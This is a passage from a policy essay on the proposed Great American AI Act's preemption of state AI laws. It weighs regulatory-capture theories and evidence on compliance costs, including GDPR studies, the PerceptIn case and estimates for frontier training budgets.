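The Mythos announcement also helped bring a Democrat into the negotiations. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill, and Trahan wrote that the announcement motivated her to join him. Her decision was at most a partial reversal, since the letter she had signed in November objected to preemption without federal protections and the new draft included some.

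But Mythos does not explain the draft's contents. Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions are copied almost word for word from SB 53, which California enacted six months before Mythos. Preemption with no federal replacement had already failed twice in Congress, so its supporters would have needed to offer something more even without Mythos. Mythos seems to have given one Democrat a reason to accept the trade.

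### The Great American AI Act

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 would combine a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with federal duties for frontier developers. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The center would get $100 million a year for three years and license independent verification organizations. Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and have it report every six months after that. These auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had obeyed the rules, which goes further than the audits in Illinois. Violations could cost $1 million a day. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

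The draft gives the freeze no delayed start date, so state laws would apparently lose their force as soon as the draft became law, up to a year before the first federal audit. According to Broadband Breakfast, the transparency and audit duties would expire after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them.

The two halves also cover different companies. The federal duties would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $50 million in revenue, with the heaviest duties starting at $500 million. The freeze would protect the development of any AI model, however small. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as a developer of the new version. States therefore could not write special rules on how a ten-person firm trains its chatbot, even though the federal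 duties would not apply to that firm. For models below the frontier, the draft would work like a shorter, narrower version of the 2025 moratorium.

### What does "specifically regulating the development" cover?

The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment: setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It exempts general laws, state common-law remedies, and laws on anything that happens upon or after deployment.

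Some commentators read this clause as displacing only the three frontier laws and any future ones like them. Bullock thinks most of the AI safety community would drop its opposition if that were clearly true. But the sponsors seem to read the clause more broadly. A document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, lists two more California laws that the draft would affect: AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated content. The office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws and preempt these two, but the draft makes no such distinction.

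Bullock expects courts to go further and ask what a state law does in practice, not just what it mentions. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he compares it with similar wording. A clause that preempts laws "relating to" a subject covers almost any law connected with it, while the federal law on spam email preempts only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. He places the new phrase between the two.

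Bullock relies on a Supreme Court case about pigs. Federal law bars states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that it considered inhumanely treated. The Court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, and upholding it would have let any state avoid preemption by rewriting its slaughterhouse rules as sales rules. Similarly, a state might forbid companies to offer a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law would probably survive as a rule on deployment if a company could comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, but a court might treat it as regulating development if the company could comply only by retraining the model. Idaho's law on conversational AI is one of the child-safety measures that Bullock considers uncertain.

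He is more confident that the draft would displace Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that he has misread the clause. The slaughterhouse case also only partly supports him because, as he admits, the federal meat law uses broader language than the draft. Until a court ruled, a small chatbot company would not know whether it still had to follow some state laws, and following them would be the cautious choice. The sponsors could remove much of this doubt by listing in the bill the laws they mean to displace.

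Even read narrowly, the draft would block laws that states have not yet written. Bullock considers this the more serious problem because the restriction would last until about 2029, and he expects the risks of advanced models to become harder to deny during that time.

### Who backed the draft, and who opposed it?

Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin joined in releasing the draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin argued that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. She also said the bill would preserve states' power to protect children, which is one of the points in dispute.

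Other Democrats rejected the draft on the day of its release. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Safety groups liked parts of the federal regime but opposed preempting state laws to get it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said that this did not justify preempting the states. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets. Labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington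 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The White House did not commit itself, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock does not say whether the decision was wise, but he argues that the government improvised it under laws written for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. He sees this as a reason for Congress to set up a federal regime soon, with a narrower preemption clause.

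## How could a change of regulator protect firms that already lead?

Both Obernolte and Trahan's draft and the narrower clause that Bullock prefers would move some decisions about AI developers from the states to Washington. That could help or hurt the leading developers through several largely independent mechanisms. Supporters of preemption most often cite the cost of complying with many laws, which is also the easiest mechanism to quantify.

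### What a patchwork costs

Suppose that complying with one state's AI law costs a company F dollars a year, whatever the company's size, and that n states have such laws. If a share s of the work is common to all of them, the company does that share once and repeats only the rest. Its total cost is then

F × (1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)).

Suppose complying with one state's law costs F = $2 million and a firm operates in three states. If the laws nearly match, with s = 0.9, the total is 2 × (1 + 2 × 0.1) = $2.4 million. If they have little in common, with s = 0.2, it is 2 × (1 + 2 × 0.8) = $5.2 million. Complying with a single national law with the same content would cost $2 million.

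| | Annual cost | Share of $10 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national law | $2.0 million | 20% | 0.010% |
| Three state laws, 90% in common | $2.4 million | 24% | 0.012% |
| Three state laws, 20% in common | $5.2 million | 52% | 0.026% |

Uniformity saves the small firm almost a third of its revenue when the three laws differ widely, but 4% when they nearly match. In the second case, the firm still spends a fifth of its revenue on compliance. Most of that spending comes from having a law at all, which a national law would not change.

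If the states exempt small firms, the $10 million firm pays nothing however many states pass laws, so a single national law saves it nothing. The $20 billion firm saves at most a few million dollars, which is trivial for a firm its size. A national law without the exemption would raise the small firm's cost from zero to $2 million. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are close to this case, since their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue and the three laws largely overlap.

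The national law could also demand more than the state laws it replaces. With s = 0.9, it saves firms money only if it costs less than 1.2 times as much as one state's law, and a new audit duty could easily push it above that. With s = 0.2, it could cost up to 2.6 times as much as one state's law and still be cheaper than complying with the separate state laws.

The patchwork argument gets stronger as more states legislate. If fifty states had laws that were 90% the same, the total cost would be $11.8 million, because the 10% that differed would add to the cost in each of the other 49 states. Under this cost model, future state laws on frontier models are therefore a greater concern than the three that exist.

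Some differences between laws cost companies much more than others. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption*, the law professor William Buzbee concedes that conflicting physical mandates and lost economies of scale can justify preemption, but he considers such cases rare. For example, a carmaker might have to build two versions of a car. The closest AI equivalent would be state laws that forced a company to train separate models, which would cost far more than filing a second report.

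In Schmalensee's model, an added cost could leave the number of rivals unchanged. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds a leader that can respond by choosing how open to make its technology, while a second developer decides whether to pay to enter. A small entry cost does not change the market outcome. If the cost is in a middle range, the leader can keep the second developer out by limiting openness. If it is higher, the second developer stays out however open the leader is. A compliance cost that raised a challenger's entry cost from the low range into the middle range would therefore give the leader a new way to deter entry.

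### Regulation that an industry acquires

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. The fixed-cost model, by contrast, treats the law as imposed on companies. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing.

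Stigler argued that an industry with political power has reason to seek protection from competition rather than cash, because newcomers would share the cash. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though he reckoned that half that sum in cash would have been equally attractive to them. A subsidy would have drawn in new refiners, while quotas kept the gains among the existing ones. He expected any industry with enough power to try to control entry, and pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

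Stigler argued that voters put up with this because each loses too little from any one policy to study it, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign. He conjectured that concentrated industries can invest more in campaigns because each company keeps more of the benefit it pays for. That fits frontier AI, where a handful of companies would share the gains from a favourable federal rule.

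Stigler also gave reasons to expect firms' control of regulation to be incomplete. Government procedure is slow and costly, and outsiders get a say. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they often benefit from regulation. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8%. His statistical evidence was mixed. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations got state licensing earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted the results were not robust.

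Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives its best-known sentence as the main example.

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at the University of Chicago, amended the theory by modelling a politician who needs support from consumers as well as producers and therefore usually gives an industry less than it wants. According to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he has since offered a less absolute version of Stigler's claim, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. His examples are drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose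 costs large firms can bear more easily than small ones. On this view, an AI safety law could be worth having and still entrench the leading developers, even if none of them asked for it.

Industries also find allies who want regulation for other reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the churches that backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales and the illegal sellers who profited from the bans. The R Street Institute applies it to AI, with safety advocates as the sincere Baptists and leading developers as the bootleggers. It argues that developers have more technical knowledge than lawmakers and can use it to influence how a law categorizes companies, so that the costs fall on others. Developers have also already paid the fixed cost of setting up lobbying operations, while future founders have nobody to speak for them. *Law Proofing the Future*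 (2026) similarly warns that technology firms that call for regulation often shape it and turn "public fears into private moats".

An alliance between developers and safety advocates is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because federal rules are normally made through such coalitions. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that federal action is most likely when a pro-regulation camp and an industry coalition can compromise.

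### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler explained why an industry might want regulation that keeps newcomers out. A theory from antitrust economics explains why a single firm might want regulation even if it raises that firm's own costs. A company that cuts prices to drive out competitors must first lose money, and it often loses more than its smaller rivals because it sells more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a company can avoid these losses by raising its rivals' production costs instead. Rivals with higher costs cut output immediately, so the leader can raise its price or gain customers even if no rival leaves the market. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the leader almost nothing.

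A leading firm gains from a costly rule if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost, holding the firm's output fixed. Suppose a rule adds $2 to small rivals' cost per unit and $0.50 to the leader's. For each $1 rise in price, the rivals would supply 3 more units and customers would buy 2 fewer. The price then rises by 2 × 3/(3 + 2) = $1.20, and the leader makes $0.70 more on each unit. If customers would instead buy 27 fewer units for each $1 rise, the price rises by only 2 × 3/(3 + 27) = $0.20, and the leader makes $0.30 less on each unit. Leading AI developers would be closer to the second case if their customers could easily switch to a downloadable model that the rule did not cover.

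Unlike the $2 in this example, most duties in the frontier laws, such as a safety framework or an annual audit, cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, show that the market price depends on the cost of producing the last unit, so these fixed costs would not push up prices among companies already in the market. But a company deciding whether to enter has to expect enough revenue to cover all its costs, including these. These duties can therefore protect the leaders mainly by discouraging entry, which the present frontier laws are unlikely to do.

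A rule that raises costs doesn't always hurt smaller firms. Using a more general version of the model in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) found that the price can fall, or that rivals' profits can rise along with the leader's. They think "collusive" can describe the latter case better than "predatory". In a joint paper, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz add that one rule can benefit both consumers and a group of producers. They propose using the theory to rule out profit-seeking as the explanation for a regulation that could not plausibly have raised rivals' costs at a profit to anyone. That would not prove that the regulation serves the public.

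The 1984 paper also models a contest in which firms bid against one another for the rule they prefer. The rule that maximises the industry's total profits wins, because the firms that gain from it can pay more than the losers would pay to stop it. AI companies that do not exist yet cannot bid, so a real contest would probably favour existing companies even more than the one in the model.

### One regulator or fifty

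None of this depends on whether the regulator is federal. Stigler thought the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support, so moving authority to Washington matters if the leading developers have more support there. Many opponents of preemption assume that they do. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that the companies would get to tell Washington what they want while state representatives could do nothing for their voters. Buzbee adds that a federal ceiling that also blocks state lawsuits removes a way of uncovering facts, since courts gather evidence differently from agencies. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* similarly argues for a federal floor, because independent bodies working in parallel come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss.

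Leading developers that want lax rules can have a better chance of getting them from one federal regulator than from several states. If the strictest state determines how they behave nationwide, they have to win over every state that might act. If they have a 60% chance of winning over any one regulator, and the outcomes are independent, they have a 60% chance with a single federal body but only about a 22% chance (0.6³) with three states.

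State regulators may be weaker than a federal one, however. If developers have a 90% chance of winning over each state's regulator, they win over all three 73% of the time, which is worse for the public than the single federal body. With five such states, the chance falls to about 59%, slightly better than with the federal body. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which is unlikely because the same companies lobby in every state and states copy one another's laws. That makes winning over all of them more likely than the figures suggest.

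*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) compares federal and state supervisors who examined the same American banks in turn, on a schedule set by law, so the banks could not choose the easier examiner. The published version reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did under the same rules. The earlier version found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision, and attributed some of the differences between states to industry capture and to the supervisors' staff. This is good evidence that state regulators can be more lenient than federal ones. But it concerns how supervisors apply rules, not who writes them, and the banks had two supervisors at once, which a federal ceiling on AI rules would generally prevent.

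States have also written rules to suit an industry. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that limits were tighter where railroads depended on short hauls, which were most exposed to competition from trucks, and looser where more farmers owned trucks.

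The leading developers might also want strict rules that challengers cannot meet. Under state regulation, they need to persuade only one large state to adopt such a rule. If each of three states has an independent 10% chance of adopting one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 10% for a single federal body. But a state can close only its own market to challengers, while a federal rule would close the whole country. A single regulator would make lenient rules easier to win. It would also make exclusionary rules harder to win, but far more valuable to the companies that want them.

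Preemption also changes who needs Congress to act. Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, argues that state regulation improves lawmaking in Congress, because companies that dislike varied state laws ask for a national one, which forces a public debate. Once Congress has displaced the state laws, the companies have less reason to ask. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, complains that advocates of regulation have no reason to compromise in Congress while they can go to whichever state already agrees with them. Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, describe environmentalists turning to the states when the federal government became unreceptive. Both arguments imply that a federal ceiling on state regulation takes bargaining power away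 from whoever wants stricter rules later. If the federal rule suited the leading developers, they could keep it by blocking changes in Congress.

A federal minimum standard can also favour some competitors. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that heavily developed states already moving toward air pollution rules gained an advantage when federal minimum standards applied to less developed states too. A company that already meets California's AI law could benefit in the same way from a federal minimum that applied to rivals who do not sell there.

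### Licences, safe harbours, shields and standards

A licence requires a company to get permission before it sells, and the wait matters more than the fee. Suppose a review takes three months and a model stays competitive for a year. A challenger with one model loses a quarter of its selling time, while a leader under the same review goes on selling its previous model. The delay can also have lasting effects if changing supplier is expensive. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises research in which firms first spend to attract customers and later profit from those who cannot easily leave. A three-month delay while large customers were choosing a supplier could therefore cost a challenger much more than three months' sales. Licences can also directly limit the number of firms. By Stigler's figures, the number of licensed interstate trucking carriers fell from 21,044 in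 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although the freight they hauled had grown immensely.

A safe harbour treats a company as complying with the law, or exempts it from other laws, if it does certain things. It favours companies that already do those things. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* describes a similar proposal by OpenAI to give the private sector relief from state AI bills in exchange for voluntary data sharing with the federal government.

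A liability shield limits lawsuits over harm. If it covers every company, it saves the most money for those with the most users, but it may matter more to a start-up that one judgment could bankrupt. Adding a condition can make the shield favor companies that already lead. Suppose a company can get the shield only by passing a certification that costs $2 million a year. A leader that expects $50 million a year in claims will pay for the certification and be protected, while a challenger that expects $500,000 will go without the shield.

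Standards can favour leaders if lawmakers base them on what the leaders already do. Suppose a new standard requires $2 million of work a year and the leader already does 90% of it. The leader pays an extra $200,000, while a challenger starting from nothing pays the full $2 million. That gap may not matter at the frontier, but a standard that prescribes a particular testing method could exclude a challenger whose method is different but just as safe. A standard that specifies the result and leaves the method open avoids most of this problem, if someone can measure the result.

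### Rules that bind only the largest firms

Thresholds reverse the fixed-cost argument. A law that applies only above $500 million in revenue imposes costs on the leaders but not on their smaller rivals, so preempting it without a replacement would favor the leaders. The figures in the fixed-cost model suggest that this would have little effect on competition, because $2.4 million is 0.012% of $20 billion. Stronger duties could matter more. If a state could block a leader from releasing a model for several months but had no such power over its smaller rivals, the rivals would have time to catch up.

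Such a law also affects companies approaching the threshold. If a challenger with $490 million in revenue grew past $500 million, it would take on the whole cost of $2.4 million, about 0.5% of its revenue. That is too little to keep a successful company from growing, but a licensing requirement that started at the same point might deter it.

### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms lead to different expectations about who lobbies for a rule and what happens to challengers after it takes effect.

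| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patchwork burdens small firms | Small firms spend a much larger share of revenue on compliance, and entry rises after one law replaces many | State laws overlap heavily or exempt small firms, and entry does not change |
| Industry acquires regulation | Leaders ask for the regulator, and it limits entry | Leaders resist the regulator, or small firms gain most from it |
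| Raising rivals' costs | Leaders back a rule that costs them money, and challengers shrink or stay out | Leaders' own costs rise more than their prices, and challengers keep growing |
| One regulator is easier to capture | Companies push for whichever level of government is friendlier, and change sides when that changes | The single regulator is tougher than the states it replaced |
| Licensing | The number of sellers stays flat or falls while demand grows | Newcomers get approval about as quickly as leaders |
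| Conditional safe harbour or liability shield | Mostly leaders qualify | Small firms qualify just as often |
| Standards based on leaders' practice | The text follows the leaders' own documents, and they change little to comply | Leaders have to change as much as challengers |
| Rules only for the largest firms | Leaders seek repeal or wider coverage, and some firms stay just below the threshold | Leaders gain no ground after repeal |

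The leading developers' support for preemption is consistent with several rows of the table, but the size of the saving helps to separate them. A company with $20 billion in revenue has little reason to fight hard for $400 000 a year, so an expensive campaign for uniformity would suggest that it fears stricter state laws later or wants something else in the federal bill. The challengers' position is more informative. If a rule protects the leaders by raising challengers' costs, the challengers should usually oppose it, unless they have not noticed the effect or expect to profit from it too.

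Without a comparison, an industry becoming more concentrated after a federal law passes is weak evidence that the law caused it. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) notes that Congress wrote the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to open telephone, cable and broadcasting markets to new competitors, and that those industries consolidated anyway because large firms could bundle services and subsidise one business with another. AI also has strong economies of scale, so the leading developers could pull further ahead after preemption for reasons unrelated to the law.

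## Do compliance costs fall harder on small firms in practice?

The fixed-cost model used a hypothetical compliance bill of $2 million. Economists have studied the actual effects of compliance costs mostly outside AI, and one of the laws they have studied most is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It limits how companies collect, share and use personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It became enforceable on 25 May 2018, so researchers can look for changes around that date.

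### Websites dropped their smaller suppliers

Most websites use outside companies to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and these suppliers handle visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular sites. They scanned each homepage 14 times between May and December 2018, using software that appeared to be a visitor in France and recorded every outside company the page contacted.

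In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the average website's number of suppliers fell 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to other suppliers. By the end of 2018, both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, the area regulators watched most closely, sites still had 6% fewer suppliers than before enforcement, and concentration was 6% higher.

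The study compares each site before and after the deadline. It has no control group, because American sites also changed how they treated European visitors. The case for blaming the law therefore rests on timing. Three-quarters of the drop came within about two days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another cause that would act so fast. The later figures are less reliable. Sites had been adding suppliers for years, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting loss. Some sites may also have brought suppliers back because regulators fined nobody in the industry until the end of 2020. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed 110,000 sites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share.

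Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large supplier because it expects better compliance and so less legal risk for itself. The fixed-cost model leaves out this effect, which can make a small supplier lose customers even if it complies fully and cheaply. An employer that is liable for a discriminatory hiring tool has the same reason to buy from a well-known company.

### Did the law halve the number of new apps?

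Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a much larger effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. They argue that the law made apps more expensive to develop and reduced what developers could earn from users' data, so an app needed more users to be worth launching. Apps launched after the law did have more users on average. The number of new apps that became popular, reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations, fell almost as much as the number launched, so the law also discouraged some apps that would have become popular.

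This study also relies on timing, because the law covers any developer with European users and few apps were clearly outside it. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Apple's store had no similar drop. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and the number in its store began falling in March 2018, about two months before the deadline. Janßen and colleagues had concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exits, but the critics say they missed this one.

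The critics are probably right that the one-third figure is too high. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, although Google also changed how its store recommended apps, which may have put some developers off. The best evidence that the law had some effect is the Janßen team's 2019 survey of 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

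Neither study is evidence against a patchwork of state laws. One purpose of the GDPR was to harmonise the differing laws of the EU's member states, though national regulators still enforce it. The best-measured case of a data law favouring big companies therefore involves a single set of rules across the EU. A strict federal AI law could also put small American firms at a disadvantage, depending on the duties it contained.

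### What an exemption does to growth

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but the exemption gives those firms a reason to stay small. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws, such as the requirement to set up a works council, start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge of companies just below 50 employees and a shortage just above. Without the threshold, the number of firms should decline smoothly with size, so the bulge indicates how much owners would give up to avoid the rules. The economists estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

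The frontier laws should lead fewer companies to stay below the threshold than the French rules do, because the French burden grows with every worker a company hires, while the frontier laws' burden hardly grows as a developer expands. The compute threshold may be easier to avoid than the revenue threshold, since a developer can stop training at 0.9 × 10^26 operations without turning away customers. Anthropic's smaller training runs are not good evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold, because Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms.

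Colorado's 2024 act partly exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees, but the law that replaced it has no exemption for small businesses that use AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The new law will therefore give companies no incentive to stay below 50 employees, but even a three-person company will have to comply.

### Where the PerceptIn figures come from

An opinion piece in Fortune arguing for federal preemption opens with PerceptIn, a start-up that "set out to navigate America's artificial intelligence regulations". According to the piece, PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 for compliance, paid more than $344,000 per project, and has since gone out of business.

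These figures come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023). Wu was chief operating officer and Liu chief executive of PerceptIn, which made small self-driving vehicles. The paper describes the company's costs in China, a European city and Japan, and includes no American cases.

*Fortune* put the budget for one project next to an average for all of the company's deployment projects. The $10,000 was the budget for a single pilot in the European city, where officials asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. Each answer led to more questions, and the work took 400 working days instead of 20 and cost $200,000. The $344,000 is the average, which Wu and Liu compare with about $150,000 of research and development per project.

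Going twenty times over budget is still a serious problem for a start-up. But the other two cases have little to do with a patchwork. In China the company spent $300,000 a year on a test site because there were no rules for such vehicles and it had to design its own tests. In Japan it spent $500,000 on promotion and preparation to win the government's confidence. Wu and Liu wanted a global standard for AI and an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which is very different from the "minimally burdensome" standard in Trump's executive order.

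The piece also reports that Harvard Kennedy School researchers found that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs cuts a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%. The source is apparently the same paper, which Wu and Liu adapted for the Kennedy School Review as *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*. The figures come from a hypothetical calculation that illustrates how fixed costs work but contains no data about any company. In it, the fixed compliance cost of a start-up with $2 million in revenue rises from $200,000 to $600,000. The same increase cuts the margin of a "tech giant" with $20 million in revenue only from 22% to 20%.

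*Fortune*'s claim that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system is also based on a European figure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives the figure as "up to" 17% and attributes it to a 2021 estimate for the EU's AI Act, made three years before the act became law. Wu and Liu cite what appears to be its basis, compliance costs of €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop.

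### The trillion-dollar estimate

Another large number in arguments about state patchworks is $1 trillion over ten years. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) projected this cost in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants Congress to preempt state privacy laws. The projection assumes that all fifty states pass privacy laws and does not cover AI laws.

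Castro and colleagues counted the privacy restrictions each state had passed since 2003 and compared the totals with the profits of each state's industries, giving more weight to industries that use a lot of software. Each additional restriction was associated with 0.39% lower profits. They counted ten new restrictions in California's privacy act, so they estimated its cost at 3.9% of the state's $1.19 trillion in private-sector profits, or $46 billion a year. The same method applied to all fifty states gave a cost of $239 billion a year by the fifteenth year. Of this, $112 billion fell on businesses outside the state that passed the law. The trillion-dollar figure is the ten-year total of these out-of-state costs.

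The regression controls for year, industry and the size of state economies, but not for other lasting differences between states. If states with many privacy laws have lower profits in some industries for unrelated reasons, the lower profits will appear to be an effect of the laws. The regression also adds up restrictions state by state, so a second state's law adds the same cost whether it copies the first or contradicts it. It therefore cannot show how much of the cost comes from differences between laws, which is the part a uniform federal law would remove.

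The study also doesn't show whether small firms pay more than their share of compliance costs. Castro and colleagues put the cost to small firms at $20–23 billion a year, but they got this figure by assuming that firms with fewer than 50 workers bear costs in proportion to their share of payroll.

### Nobody has measured what the state AI laws cost

There appears to be no published measurement of what SB 53 or Colorado's law costs a company. Colorado's 2024 act never took effect and its replacement starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, so its costs could not have been measured yet. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the California Legislature analysed the bill's costs to the state, not to developers. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) likewise covers the state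 government's costs.

Forecasts have been used in place of the missing evidence. The Common Sense Institute (2025) predicted that Colorado's first act would eliminate about 40,000 jobs by 2030. It assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1% in six industries and put that increase into an economic model, so the prediction depends on the 1% being right. It separately estimated that the technology sector would lose about 30,000 jobs. For that estimate, it took a 40% drop in the money raised per venture deal, which other economists had found in Europe after the GDPR, and applied it to the growth of the whole sector.

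The closest thing to a cost estimate for a smaller firm comes from official forecasts for California's rules on privacy risk assessments and automated decisions. Rinehart (2025) reviews them in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute. The forecasts are $6,768 for the risk assessment and $21,874 to $32,810 for the automated-decision rules in the first year, then 15–30% of that in later years. The rules cover companies with more than about $25 million in revenue and smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. At the top of the range, the first-year total would be 0.16% of revenue for a $25 million company and 2% for a $2 million one.

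Rinehart thinks the official estimates are too low, partly because small businesses often have to hire outsiders. At the market rates he quotes, the same hours would cost the $2 million company about $160,000, or 8% of its revenue. He also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. Their estimates were mostly higher than the state's, but they aren't evidence of what companies pay.

### Compliance bills and training budgets

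The sums are much larger for frontier developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, costs about $100 million. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projections for late 2027 are $1–3 billion per model.

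There is no measured compliance cost to compare with these budgets, so the table uses rough estimates. The Biden administration proposed requiring frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter, and officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Critics called that estimate far too low, and Rinehart quotes a payments executive who put the cost at up to $815,500 a year. The table also includes the fixed-cost model's $2.4 million for three overlapping state laws and a deliberately high $10 million for a regime with extensive audits.

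| Annual compliance bill | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of $1 billion | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $815,500 (high estimate for the proposed federal reports) | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| $2.4 million (three similar state laws) | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| $10 million (supposed heavy audits) | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) reached similar estimates. It forecast that the strictest version of the EU's rules for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find the cost small, though it says its assumptions were conservative.

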